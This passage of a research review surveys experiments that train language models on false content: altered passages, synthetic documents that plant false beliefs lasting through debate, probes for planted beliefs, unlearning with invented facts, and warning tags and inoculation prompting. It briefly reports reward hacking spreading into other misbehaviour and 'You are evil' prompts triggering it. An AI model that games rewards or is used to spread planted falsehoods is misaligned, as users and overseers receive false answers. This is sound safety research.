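Researchers also use edits without retraining. *UNMASK* (2026) uses one language model to propose surface patterns that a classifier might rely on, and another to write edits that check them. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) applies edits when a model is in use. The criticisms from 2020 and 2021 still matter because an edit can only test or correct a cue that somebody thought to change.

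### Passages altered to be false

A related method uses false text. Many question-answering systems give a model a passage to read. If the passage is true, the model can find the answer there or recall it from earlier training, and it earns the same reward either way. If someone changes the passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, a model asked whom the United States fought has to read the passage to answer "Taiwan", because a model that relies on memory answers "Germany".

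Training a model to answer "Taiwan" here resembles training it on marked falsehoods, with the passage as the mark. The model might likewise become more likely to give the false answer when the passage is missing. Testing this requires asking it questions without a passage.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, altered passages by replacing a name, date or number with another of the same kind. They tested T5, a transformer, on questions it had answered correctly before the passages were altered. Among answers that matched either the model's memory or the altered passage, they measured the share that matched memory. This share was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had also appeared in training. Adding altered passages to the training data cut it to 1.9%.

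With unaltered passages, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on questions whose answers had not appeared in training, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on questions about news articles. On the training questions, it fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, probably because the model was answering from memory less often. Longpre and colleagues do not report testing the model without a passage, so it is unclear whether the model had lost the facts or only stopped using them.

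They also tried nonsensical replacements before this training, such as a passage in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven. When they replaced a date or number with a word of another kind, the model gave the remembered answer rather than the replacement at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. This looks like a crude sense of what can be true, and the researchers suggest it may offer some protection against misinformation. Training a model to copy whatever the passage says could weaken that protection.

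### Keeping memory separate from the passage

Of the three main experiments with altered passages, only *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the model could still answer from memory. It trained T5 to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. For example, when a passage said that the actor Freddie Highmore was the first person on the Moon, the model answered "Freddie Highmore" from the passage and "Neil Armstrong" from memory.

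Some training examples had an empty or unrelated passage, so the correct passage answer was "unanswerable". The comparison model in the first row below never saw a passage and gave only one answer. The last two columns show how often the remembered answer was right when there was no passage.

| Training examples | Followed altered passage | Rejected unrelated passage | Memory, all questions | Memory, answers not seen in training |
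|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | – | – | 27.7% | 9.8% |
| True and altered passages | 76.9% | – | 20.7% | 7.4% |
| True, empty and unrelated passages | 64.6% | 35.6% | 25.4% | 10.1% |
| All four kinds | 84.9% | 99.5% | 31.1% | 7.4% |

The model trained on true and altered passages had worse recall than the model trained on questions alone. But it was never trained to answer without a passage, so its lower score may reflect an unfamiliar format rather than lost knowledge. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both models were trained to answer without a passage. Adding altered passages raised overall recall from 25.4% to 31.1%, but lowered it from 10.1% to 7.4% on answers that had not appeared in training.

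Most of the apparent gain in memory therefore came from reusing answers seen during training. The evidence of a loss is also weak. Judging from the percentages, only about 340 questions had unseen answers, so the difference between 10.1% and 7.4% is about nine questions. The results are enough to conclude that the training did not destroy factual recall, but not that it left recall intact.

When given an unrelated passage, the model trained without altered passages usually failed to answer "unanswerable" and mostly gave its remembered answer twice. Adding altered passages to the training data made it answer "unanswerable" almost every time. Training on false data therefore helped the model detect missing evidence, at least in this easy case. Neeman and colleagues point out that passages on the right topic would be harder to reject than these, which had nothing to do with the question.

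### Using a model's own fabrications

Replacing one name or date often makes a passage inconsistent. For example, a new date of birth may not match the age given. Köksal, Aksitov and Chang (2023), in *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models*, had a language model write whole false passages instead. The model answered each trivia question 24 times, writing a supporting passage each time. The researchers kept answers that were wrong but matched their passages. One passage listed Shirley Conran's novels as Judy Blume's. This gave them 19,327 examples, about a quarter as many as in TriviaQA, the human-made dataset that supplied the questions.

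They trained T5 models with 3 billion parameters and scored them by how many words their answers shared with the right ones:

| Training data | TriviaQA score | Average on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 85.2 | 62.4 |
| Machine-written true passages | 83.3 | 63.6 |
| Machine-written false passages | 81.7 | 65.7 |
| TriviaQA and false passages | 85.3 | 65.3 |

The second row used the same number of machine-written examples as the third, but with correct answers. Most experiments with false data lack this kind of control. The improvement on other datasets was 1.2 points with true machine-written passages and 3.3 points with false ones, a difference of 2.1 points. Adding the original data back removed the loss on TriviaQA.

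All these tests, including the one on TriviaQA, supplied a passage. The model could have taken its answers from the passage, so the recovered score doesn't show that it could still identify who wrote the novels without one. Köksal and colleagues found good evidence that false passages teach a model reading comprehension, but they did not test whether the false answers had affected its answers when no passage was supplied.

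### Faithfulness and truth

Answering "Freddie Highmore" shows that a model can follow a passage. Highmore was born in 1992, so he could not have walked on the Moon in 1969, but a model that didn't know his age would score just as well. Both kinds of experiment in this section test whether a model uses the right cues, such as the words that express a verdict, or the passage rather than memory. They can't establish whether the model knows what is possible, and that knowledge may even lower its score on the altered-passage tests.

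Newer models follow false inputs much more reliably than T5 did, even without special training. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) asked nine openly available models to turn short lists of facts into sentences. Some lists were true, some had names or dates swapped to make them false, and some used invented names. Most of the facts were obscure ones about Czech and Slovak subjects, and the models wrote in four languages. Another model, Kimi K3, scored each text from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it followed its list.

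The average was 4.49 for true lists and 4.44 for false ones. This small difference may come from the scoring. In a sample that people also scored, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points on true lists and 0.16 on false ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose scores agreed less well with the human ones, scored false lists 0.18 points lower than true ones, more than three times the gap in Kimi's scores. A researcher who had used only DeepSeek could have concluded that disbelief makes models noticeably less faithful.

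A model can only disbelieve a list if it recognises that the list is false, so Kochelka and colleagues also asked each model to classify the lists as true, false or fictional. The two largest models were right 52% and 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. They scored 4.94 on lists they classified as true and 4.92 on lists they classified as false. The three smallest models showed a larger difference, 3.88 against 3.44, but their classifications were barely better than guesses, so it is hard to attribute the difference to disbelief.

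The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the larger models make more mistakes when the input conflicts with what they learned in training. Restating a list is easy, though, and memory may interfere more when a model has to answer a question. Kochelka and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Sun, Bai and Dredze, which found that the effect of such conflicts depends on the task.

Models did sometimes answer from memory instead of from the altered passage. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true date, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because he had not yet been born. The scoring counts this rejection as an error, even though the model correctly recognised an impossible date. Training on altered passages would discourage such a response, and none of these experiments tested whether a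 model trained that way can still recognise an impossible claim when asked.

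## Experiments that train models on false claims as if true

In the experiments with altered passages, a false answer always had a visible source in the passage. Other experiments train a model to state false claims as plain fact. If the model then makes more errors, there are three likely explanations. It may treat the false claim as true and reason from it. It may have picked up a general habit of making things up. Or the finetuning may have damaged what it already knew, which can happen with true text too. The explanations predict different errors:

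| Explanation | Where errors should appear | Effect of the same training on true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | The planted claim and whatever follows from it | No false belief |
| Habit of fabrication | Any subject, especially where the model lacks the answer | Fewer errors |
| Damage from finetuning | Knowledge close to the new material, or the output as a whole | Similar errors |

### Planting a false claim

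The most detailed evidence on changed belief comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They used synthetic document finetuning to plant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. The procedure had four steps:

1. Start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including supporting evidence and consequences.
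2. Have a language model list types of document (such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers), think of specific documents of each type, write them in full and then revise them.
3. Put a short tag before each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without this step, the finetuned model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
4. Finetune the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages with the usual next-token loss, leaving the tag itself out of the loss.

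The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens, so each claim took about 20 million tokens. The claims came in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the model's training data, which ends earlier |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
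| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The documents were most effective at instilling a claim when they stated it directly and agreed with one another. Realism mattered much less, and attributing the claim to well-known institutions made no clear difference. Models adopted most claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but more documents helped with the egregious ones. For one egregious claim, training on 2,000 repeated documents instead of 40,000 different ones, for the same number of steps, lowered the share of answers that agreed with the claim from 80% to 50%.

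### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues measured "belief depth", or how closely a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They compared synthetic document finetuning with two other methods. One put the claim in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 prompts. The other, AlphaEdit, changed the parameters that link a subject to a fact.

The researchers first tested whether a model used a false claim in tasks that didn't mention it. One claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers asked for software to run a smart oven, advice on safety in commercial kitchens, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at a given temperature. Another language model judged whether each answer fit the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.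 Finetuned and prompted models used most of the claims in these tasks, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't. Training on more varied documents had little effect on answers to direct questions but made models use the claims much more in the indirect tasks. The finetuned models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

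When challenged, the finetuned models were more likely than the prompted ones to keep asserting the false claims. In August 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion rights from the state constitution, but the planted claim was that it had passed by 52% to 48%. In one exchange, the researchers told the finetuned model that its own answer had come from a different model with false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with it. The model questioned a detail, whether a court was still blocking a resulting ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model corrected the error. Finetuned models also kept most claims through four rounds of debate with another model, and when told that someone had just finetuned them on something false.

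These models were probably not just pretending. When the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it often stopped pretending. The finetuned models kept to the false claim much more often in the same situations, at least for subtle claims and events before the cutoff.

Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens also had almost no effect on the answers of Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, after six false claims were planted in it. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes, but it still chose 450°F. It switched between the false claim and the true one during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Across model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models held the false claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. Slocum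 and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question what they firmly believe, and that future training might change this.

Outside evidence had a much bigger effect. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth, agreement with the false claims fell sharply. The original model shifted toward the false claims to a similar degree when the search returned the false account, so both results probably reflect a general tendency to trust search results rather than suppressed knowledge coming back.

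### Why claims against basic knowledge stay brittle

Under Newton's inverse square law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter. Under an inverse cube law, the force would fall to an eighth, and planets could not keep stable orbits. After training on documents that assumed the cube law, the model used it to solve physics problems. Yet when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the cube law, it identified the law as false. Training on egregious claims also often failed to make a model choose the false world over the true one after reading full descriptions of both.

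This is partly because false documents that outnumber true ones make a false claim more probable only in contexts where the two compete. The original training data would have contained the inverse square law in many other settings, including derivations, solved problems and discussions of orbits. When asked to find the error in a physics text, the model probably draws on what it learned from that older material, which the synthetic documents did little to change. Few texts mention Dustin Johnson's choice of golf league, and little else depends on it, so 40,000 documents can change almost everything the model has learned about it.

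The model's probabilities before finetuning predicted which false claims it would adopt. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option and recorded the log probability of the false option. Across the 24 claims, this log probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in most measures of success (r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted success only weakly.

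So a model can have a graded sense of plausibility that affects what it learns, even when it cannot report that sense accurately. The correlation doesn't prove that low probability causes the resistance, since the implausible claims were often scientific laws with many consequences and the plausible ones were often single events. But it suggests that false beliefs last longest when the claims could easily have been true, and that claims contradicting basic science meet the most resistance.

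Other established associations can be just as hard to override. Models that learn to reward hack, meaning to exploit flaws in how a task is scored, can begin to misbehave in unrelated situations. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, then rewarded them for doing it. The models spoke favourably of reward hacking, as intended, but the misbehaviour still spread to other situations. Telling the models during the later training that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the spread. In these experiments, synthetic documents had predictable effects on later learning when they added a new association, but unpredictable effects when they had to replace an old one.

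### What probes reveal about a planted belief

A model might act as though a claim were true even if its activations still represented the claim as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations for ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to each planted claim and the truth it replaced. They counted a claim as successfully planted when the probe classified it as true and the truth as false. Finetuning and prompting both succeeded for most claims, but not for the egregious ones.

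This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompted models also passed, even though they had often abandoned their claims under pressure. The probe evidently can't distinguish a firm belief from one that a model drops after a single challenge. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the related concern that truth probes may detect how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it.

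In a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also included 20 unplanted facts in the test, for 60 topics in all. They fitted a probe to 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. Here the probe could learn from planted falsehoods, so it would find any single direction in the activations that separated them from truths. It identified most of the false claims, but missed every after-cutoff claim and three of the five before-cutoff ones.

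The 20 planted truths are a control. Without them, a probe could succeed by detecting which claims came from synthetic documents, whether or not they were true. When the researchers left out the planted truths, the probe did catch more of the before-cutoff claims.

Even with this control, Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference doesn't mean the model disbelieves a claim. Their synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe's direction partly matched features for how normal or unusual something was. It also matched features for hypothetical situations, which could mean that the model treats some planted claims as suppositions, but the probe may just have picked up the writing style. Conversely, a planted claim that the probe didn't distinguish from genuine knowledge could still differ from it in a way that no single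 direction captures.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that synthetic document finetuning does not solve the usual problems of identifying a model's beliefs. The model may be playing a role, or it may hold the belief only in some contexts. The gravity result is a clear example of the second problem. For the more plausible claims, the model's behaviour under pressure is better evidence of belief than either kind of probe.

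### Spread to other subjects

Most of these tests concerned the planted claim and its consequences. But Slocum and colleagues found that, without precautions, the claim could intrude on other subjects. For example, a model trained on a false story about an ALS drug might mention the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. The training made the topic more prominent but didn't necessarily make the model worse at recognising falsehoods in general. Sutradhar and Roger's finding that planted claims narrowed the gap between real and invented things is more direct evidence of a general effect.

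Studies of unlearning test for such an effect on a larger scale. Unlearning aims to remove selected knowledge from a model, such as private information, while leaving the rest intact. One approach trains the model on invented facts to replace the real ones. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with suppressing the real facts and with training the model to refuse, targeting knowledge of 200 public figures. The table gives the share of non-hallucinated answers on HaluEval, a benchmark unrelated to those people, and one model's accuracy on other unrelated questions.

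| Training | Llama-3-8B, HaluEval | Mistral-7B, HaluEval | Llama-3-8B, unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 81.9% | 92.1% |
| Suppress true text (gradient ascent) | 65.7% | 77.2% | 79.3% |
| Suppress true text (negative preference optimisation) | 66.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| Imitate refusals | 85.1% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Prefer refusals, by DPO | 91.8% | 71.5% | 68.9% |
| Imitate invented passages | 38.2% | 70.6% | 53.2% |
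| Prefer invented passages, by DPO | 44.9% | 33.5% | 41.0% |
| Prefer invented answers (AltPO) | 45.4% | 56.6% | 52.8% |

On Llama, all three methods that used false targets did far worse than suppression, which scored about 66%. Suppression is a fairer comparison than refusal, whose scores are misleadingly high. Ye and colleagues suspect that the refusal-trained models declined many harmless questions and that HaluEval's scoring rewarded this.

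The contrast is weaker on Mistral. Imitating invented passages gave a HaluEval score of 70.6%, barely below the 71.5% for preferring refusals. Imitation also removed less of the target knowledge, lowering accuracy on the 200 people by 15 percentage points, compared with 24 for the refusal method. For each point of forgetting, the HaluEval score fell by 0.77 points with imitation and 0.43 with the refusal method. This adjustment restores some of the difference, but the ratio is unreliable when a method causes so little forgetting. The two preference methods with false targets did much more harm on Mistral, so the effect isn't limited to Llama.

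Ye and colleagues call this "hallucination spillover" and attribute it to a persistent bias towards fabrication. They distinguish it from ordinary forgetting, but their formal definition covers any rise in wrong answers on unrelated subjects, which forgetting would also cause. Forgetting is a serious possibility here, because the methods with false targets also caused the greatest loss of unrelated knowledge, as the last column of the table shows. The experiment also had no comparison group of models trained on new but true passages. It is good evidence that these methods harm reliability beyond their targets, but much weaker evidence that they do so by teaching models a habit of making things up.

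### False worlds that contradict themselves

Invented facts can also contradict each other. In a typical unlearning dataset, Stephen King might be born in Beijing in one passage and in Tokyo in another. Some conflicts are harder to spot, as when separate changes to someone's father and grandfather produce an impossible family tree. Ye and colleagues argue that such conflicts are a second source of harm.

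They measured conflict between passages by comparing gradients. A passage's gradient gives the direction in which the model's parameters should change to fit it, and the cosine similarity of two gradients ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). Nearly half the pairs of invented passages had negative similarity, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true ones.

As a simplified example of conflicting gradients, suppose one passage has the gradient (1, 3) and another (1, −3), where the first number covers what the passages have in common and the second covers which city the model names. Their cosine similarity is (1 − 9) ÷ 10, or −0.8. The average gradient is (1, 0), so training on both passages moves the model in the shared direction without changing which city it names. If the passages share a confident tone about a wrong birthplace, contradictory falsehoods could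 teach the model to fabricate without teaching it any particular belief. Ye and colleagues did not test this possibility. Their explanation is that conflicting gradients make training unstable and disturb other knowledge.

To remove the conflicts, they gave each person one consistent set of invented attributes, generated 500 passages from it, and replaced any passage that departed from it. The average similarity rose to 0.694, and negative pairs almost disappeared. Some of that rise may come from repetition, since all the passages about a person now shared the same details. The researchers then trained Llama on different mixtures of the old and new passages:

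| Share of consistent passages | Accuracy on target people (lower is better) | Accuracy on unrelated questions | TriviaQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.8% | 57.2% | 47.5 |
| 50% | 50.2% | 57.7% | 47.6 |
| 90% | 50.9% | 63.4% | 47.8 |
| 100% | 37.6% | 56.6% | 44.1 |

Fully consistent passages made the model forget more about the target people, but they didn't protect unrelated knowledge, which the 90% mixture preserved best. Conflict therefore seems to be a better explanation for why invented facts replace real ones inefficiently than for the wider damage. This agrees with Slocum and colleagues' finding that consistent documents plant a claim more effectively. Ye and colleagues did not report HaluEval scores for the consistent passages, so it is unclear whether they cause less hallucination than contradictory ones.

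### New facts that are true

Researchers had suspected for some years that teaching a model unfamiliar facts, even true ones, would encourage it to hallucinate, because it would learn to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google language model. The researchers used real facts because they were concerned that invented ones might affect the model differently.

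The researchers first tested which facts the model knew by collecting 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then finetuned the model on question sets of equal size with different proportions of known and unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best accuracy on separate questions, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones beforehand made almost no difference. The harm came with further training, as the model memorised the rest. A simple equation fitted the results well (R² of 0.86):

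test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the whole training set. If half the examples are unknown, the equation gives an accuracy of about 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. If the model also learns the unknown examples, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%.

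The harm extended to kinds of question that were not in the training data. Learning where obscure places are, for example, could make the model worse at naming who founded an organisation. The model also got worse at answering questions about facts it had known well. After full training on unknown facts alone, it answered only 55.8% of the test questions in the best-known category correctly, compared with 98.4% after training on well-known facts. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had learned to give answers that were not based on what it knew.

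Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented much of the harm. When half the training questions were unknown, the fully trained model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across the whole test, it got 34% of the questions right and 21% wrong, compared with 39% right and 61% wrong under ordinary training.

Later studies cited in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found that unknown facts also increased hallucination in long passages and in ordinary instruction data, not just in short questions. The rise in hallucination after unlearning could therefore be partly because the invented facts were new, rather than because they were false.

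### Separating damage, habit and belief

Gekhman and a new group of co-authors later proposed a different explanation. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the harm to interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs similar facts the model already holds. They count a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before finetuning. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. It stayed near 96% when the training set contained only known facts.

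To separate interference from a habit of guessing, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented places, realistic names lowered accuracy on real ones by 39 points, while random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. With 10,000 places, mixing random pieces into the realistic names gave intermediate results:

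| Names of invented places | Similarity to real cities in the model's activations | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Mostly random | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Partly random | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of memory in which similar subjects share storage. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score for Greece when someone asks about Milan:

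change in score = learning rate × effect on the answer "Greece" × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

One new fact has little effect, but many overlapping ones can add up until the model scores Greece above Italy. A fact is less likely to change if the model scores it far above the next answer. The equation is a simplification that predicts the order of the results in the table but not their size.

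All of these places were invented, so fabricated content alone can't explain the difference between the two kinds of name. The experiment doesn't fully rule out a habit of guessing, though, because a string like "Loc_fcfb46ee" looks so unlike a normal place name that the model might learn to guess only when it sees such a string. Activations for real cities shifted about twice as far after training on realistic names as after training on random identifiers, which is further evidence for interference.

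The remedy also fits this explanation. The researchers briefly trained the model on known facts, froze a copy, and then penalised the model for moving away from the copy's output probabilities as it learned the new facts. Accuracy on known facts left out of training fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new material. If a habit of answering every question had caused the earlier drop, the remedy should have helped less, because the training examples still rewarded an answer each time.

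Other findings suggest that both explanations could be right. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts, as interference would predict. It also describes a study in which models responded to unfamiliar questions much as they had learned to respond to unfamiliar training examples. This behavior is closer to a habit, which fits the success of training on "I don't know" answers.

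Finetuning can also stop a model from giving valid answers, which an experimenter could easily mistake for an effect of false content. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), models trained on true or false statements had to say whether group A or group B contained a country's capital. The Llama model trained on false statements gave no valid answer to 648 of 768 prompts, and answered B to all the rest. But the Llama model trained on true statements did worse, repeating the same passage in response to all 768. A Gemma model trained on true statements did this 271 times. Both of these models had answered all 12 direct factual questions correctly, so a simple check of their knowledge would not have revealed the problem. The models had probably overfitted to a small set of background texts repeated during training.

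Damage of this kind can't explain the main results of synthetic document finetuning. A model with damaged knowledge of baking might give various wrong temperatures, and a model that had learned to fabricate might invent a new one each time. Slocum and colleagues' models consistently favoured 450°F, applied it to oven maintenance and defended it in argument. A changed belief explains that behaviour much better, at least for claims that were already plausible to the model. Interference has the strongest experimental support so far as an explanation for the rise in hallucination on unrelated subjects, although Kaplan and colleagues tested it on new facts and not on the false replacements used in unlearning.

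## Experiments that mark the false data as false

In the earlier mixture calculation, perfectly marking the false documents had the same effect on unmarked text as deleting them. If real models behaved this way, a developer could train on any amount of false text without planting a false belief, as long as every false document carried a warning. Slocum and colleagues tried such warnings when planting false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, and the warnings made little or no difference for most claims.

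### Warnings on documents and chats

The researchers put a warning at the top of every synthetic document. A short version described the text as a synthetic document "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue.

Both versions weakened belief in the egregious claims, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. More conspicuous wording, such as calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", didn't help. Teaching the model about synthetic document finetuning beforehand, by training it on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the technique, didn't help either.

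A model can evidently recognise false text when asked and still learn from it. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the warnings and recognised that the text was false. Even without warnings, the original Llama model rated the documents on many of the claims as highly synthetic, but it still adopted those claims in training.

Telling the model to pretend worked much better. For this test, the researchers trained on synthetic chats instead of documents. Each chat began with a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation, which gave the false story, said it was false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer held the false beliefs. Further tests showed that the instruction and the chat format both contributed:

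| Mark | In documents | In chats |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that the content is false | Weaker belief in egregious claims only | Weaker belief in egregious claims only |
| Instruction to pretend it is true | No belief in egregious claims, and less success on a test that compares the false world with the true one | No belief in any grade of claim |

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction sends the training updates to a part of the model that handles role-play, leaving its ordinary beliefs unchanged. They didn't look for such a part in the model's activations. A simpler explanation, based on the arithmetic of training, doesn't require one.

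### Why some marks protect and others don't

Training on marked text raises the probability of the text after the mark. It can do this by changing what the model predicts only after the mark, or everywhere. If every document about the claim is marked, both changes fit the data equally well. The mark protects the model only if the model's prediction of the false text comes to depend on the mark.

An invented example shows how much can carry over. The log odds of a claim with probability P are log(P ÷ (1 − P)). Suppose a model starts with log odds of −4 for a false claim, or a probability of about 2%, and fitting the marked documents requires +4, or about 98%. Let k be the share of the change that carries over to unmarked text:

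change without the mark = k × change with the mark

In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable number that affects all text and another that affects only marked text. Each marked document raises both numbers equally, so k is ½. If the mark has no effect on the model, k is 1.

| Effect of the mark before training | Change still needed | Probability without the mark afterwards, k = ½ | Probability without the mark afterwards, k = 1 |
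|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 50% | 98% |
| Raises the log odds from −4 to +2 | 2 | 5% | 12% |

Training has little to change when the mark already makes the model assert the false claim, as an instruction to pretend does. Slocum and colleagues found that the original model, when told to pretend, already gave the false answers to direct questions, so training it on the chats would have changed little. A warning, by contrast, doesn't require the model to assert anything. The longer warning also contained the false story, so seeing the story can't by itself be what protected the model in the chats.

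Inoculation prompting uses the same principle to control bad behaviour. Researchers train a model on examples that contain an unwanted trait, along with an instruction that asks for the trait, and remove the instruction after training. Jose and Stastny's successful remedy for reward hacking was a form of inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) sketches a mathematical model much like the one above. It reports that the more bad behaviour an instruction draws out before training, the less remains afterwards.

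The method therefore depends on the model following the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts asking for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, possibly because the models refused. The most effective of ten rewordings told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". A model trained to refuse to state falsehoods might similarly get little protection from an instruction to pretend.

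The model also retains the unwanted material. Another 2025 paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* trained models on insecure code with a system prompt describing a malicious, evil assistant. The trained models very rarely misbehaved without a system prompt, but readily did so when given the prompt "You are evil". Prompts about writing insecure or even secure code also caused some misbehaviour. If the same is true of false claims, a model that learned them under an instruction to pretend could repeat them when a user's request resembles that instruction.

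Unmarked true text on the same subject also protects the model, because it pushes k towards zero. The mixture calculation included such text, so the model had to use the mark to fit both the true and the false text. Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, but few of these would have discussed the Kansas abortion vote or the chemistry of Roman concrete.

The neutral tag in their standard procedure provides some evidence for this explanation. With the tag, the models raised the planted topic less often in unrelated answers, but they still believed the claim without it. The web pages had no tag and were mostly about other topics, so a model could learn to raise the planted topic only after the tag. But the pages contained little that contradicted the claim, so training on them did little to make the model's belief depend on the tag.

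None of these experiments measured k for a false claim, so the explanation is an inference. It also doesn't fully explain why warnings weakened belief in egregious claims. Perhaps the model had already learned enough physics to connect the warning with the inverse cube law, but not enough about Roman concrete to connect it with the methane claim.

### Tagged claims and the sense of reality

The results so far concern belief in the marked claims. Sutradhar and Roger tested whether a tag also protects a model's judgement of things the documents never mention. Their tag contained the document's claim rather than a warning. They wanted the model to believe whatever the tag contained but behave normally without a tag.

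They measured this with the question about orrenite, the invented mineral. For each thing e, they took the model's probabilities for the next word and calculated

p(e) = P("real") ÷ [P("real") + P("fictional")]

They averaged p(e) over three wordings of the question and three choices of system prompt. Then

reality separation = mean p(e) for real things − mean p(e) for fictional things

The main test had 24 pairs, each matching an invented thing with a real one of the same type. For example, one pair matched the invented mineral orrenite with olivine, and another matched the invented Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. A further 24 pairs matched famous fictional things with real ones, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. All the models were versions of Qwen3-8B. The untagged figures are averages over 25 models, each trained on documents about a single false fact.

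| Model | Separation, invented things | Mean p, their real matches | Mean p, invented things | Separation, famous fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.992 |
| Trained on untagged false documents | 0.620 | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.925 |
| Trained on documents with tagged claims | 0.842 | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.985 |

All of the lost separation came from accepting invented things as real, while confidence in real things held steady. None of the invented things exist, so a mean probability of 0.343 that they do is overconfident by 34 percentage points. The tagged model is overconfident by about 12 points.

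These averages are better evidence of poor calibration than of poor discrimination. Sutradhar and Roger did not report how often an invented thing scored higher than a real one, so the model's ability to rank real things above invented ones may have declined much less than the gap between their average scores.

The estimates are also fairly imprecise because they rest on only 24 pairs. The tagged model's 95% interval (0.755 to 0.916) overlaps the original model's (0.848 to 0.995), while the interval for the untagged models (0.534 to 0.705) lies below both. The untagged models therefore fairly clearly did worse, but it is less clear how far the tagged model fell below the original.

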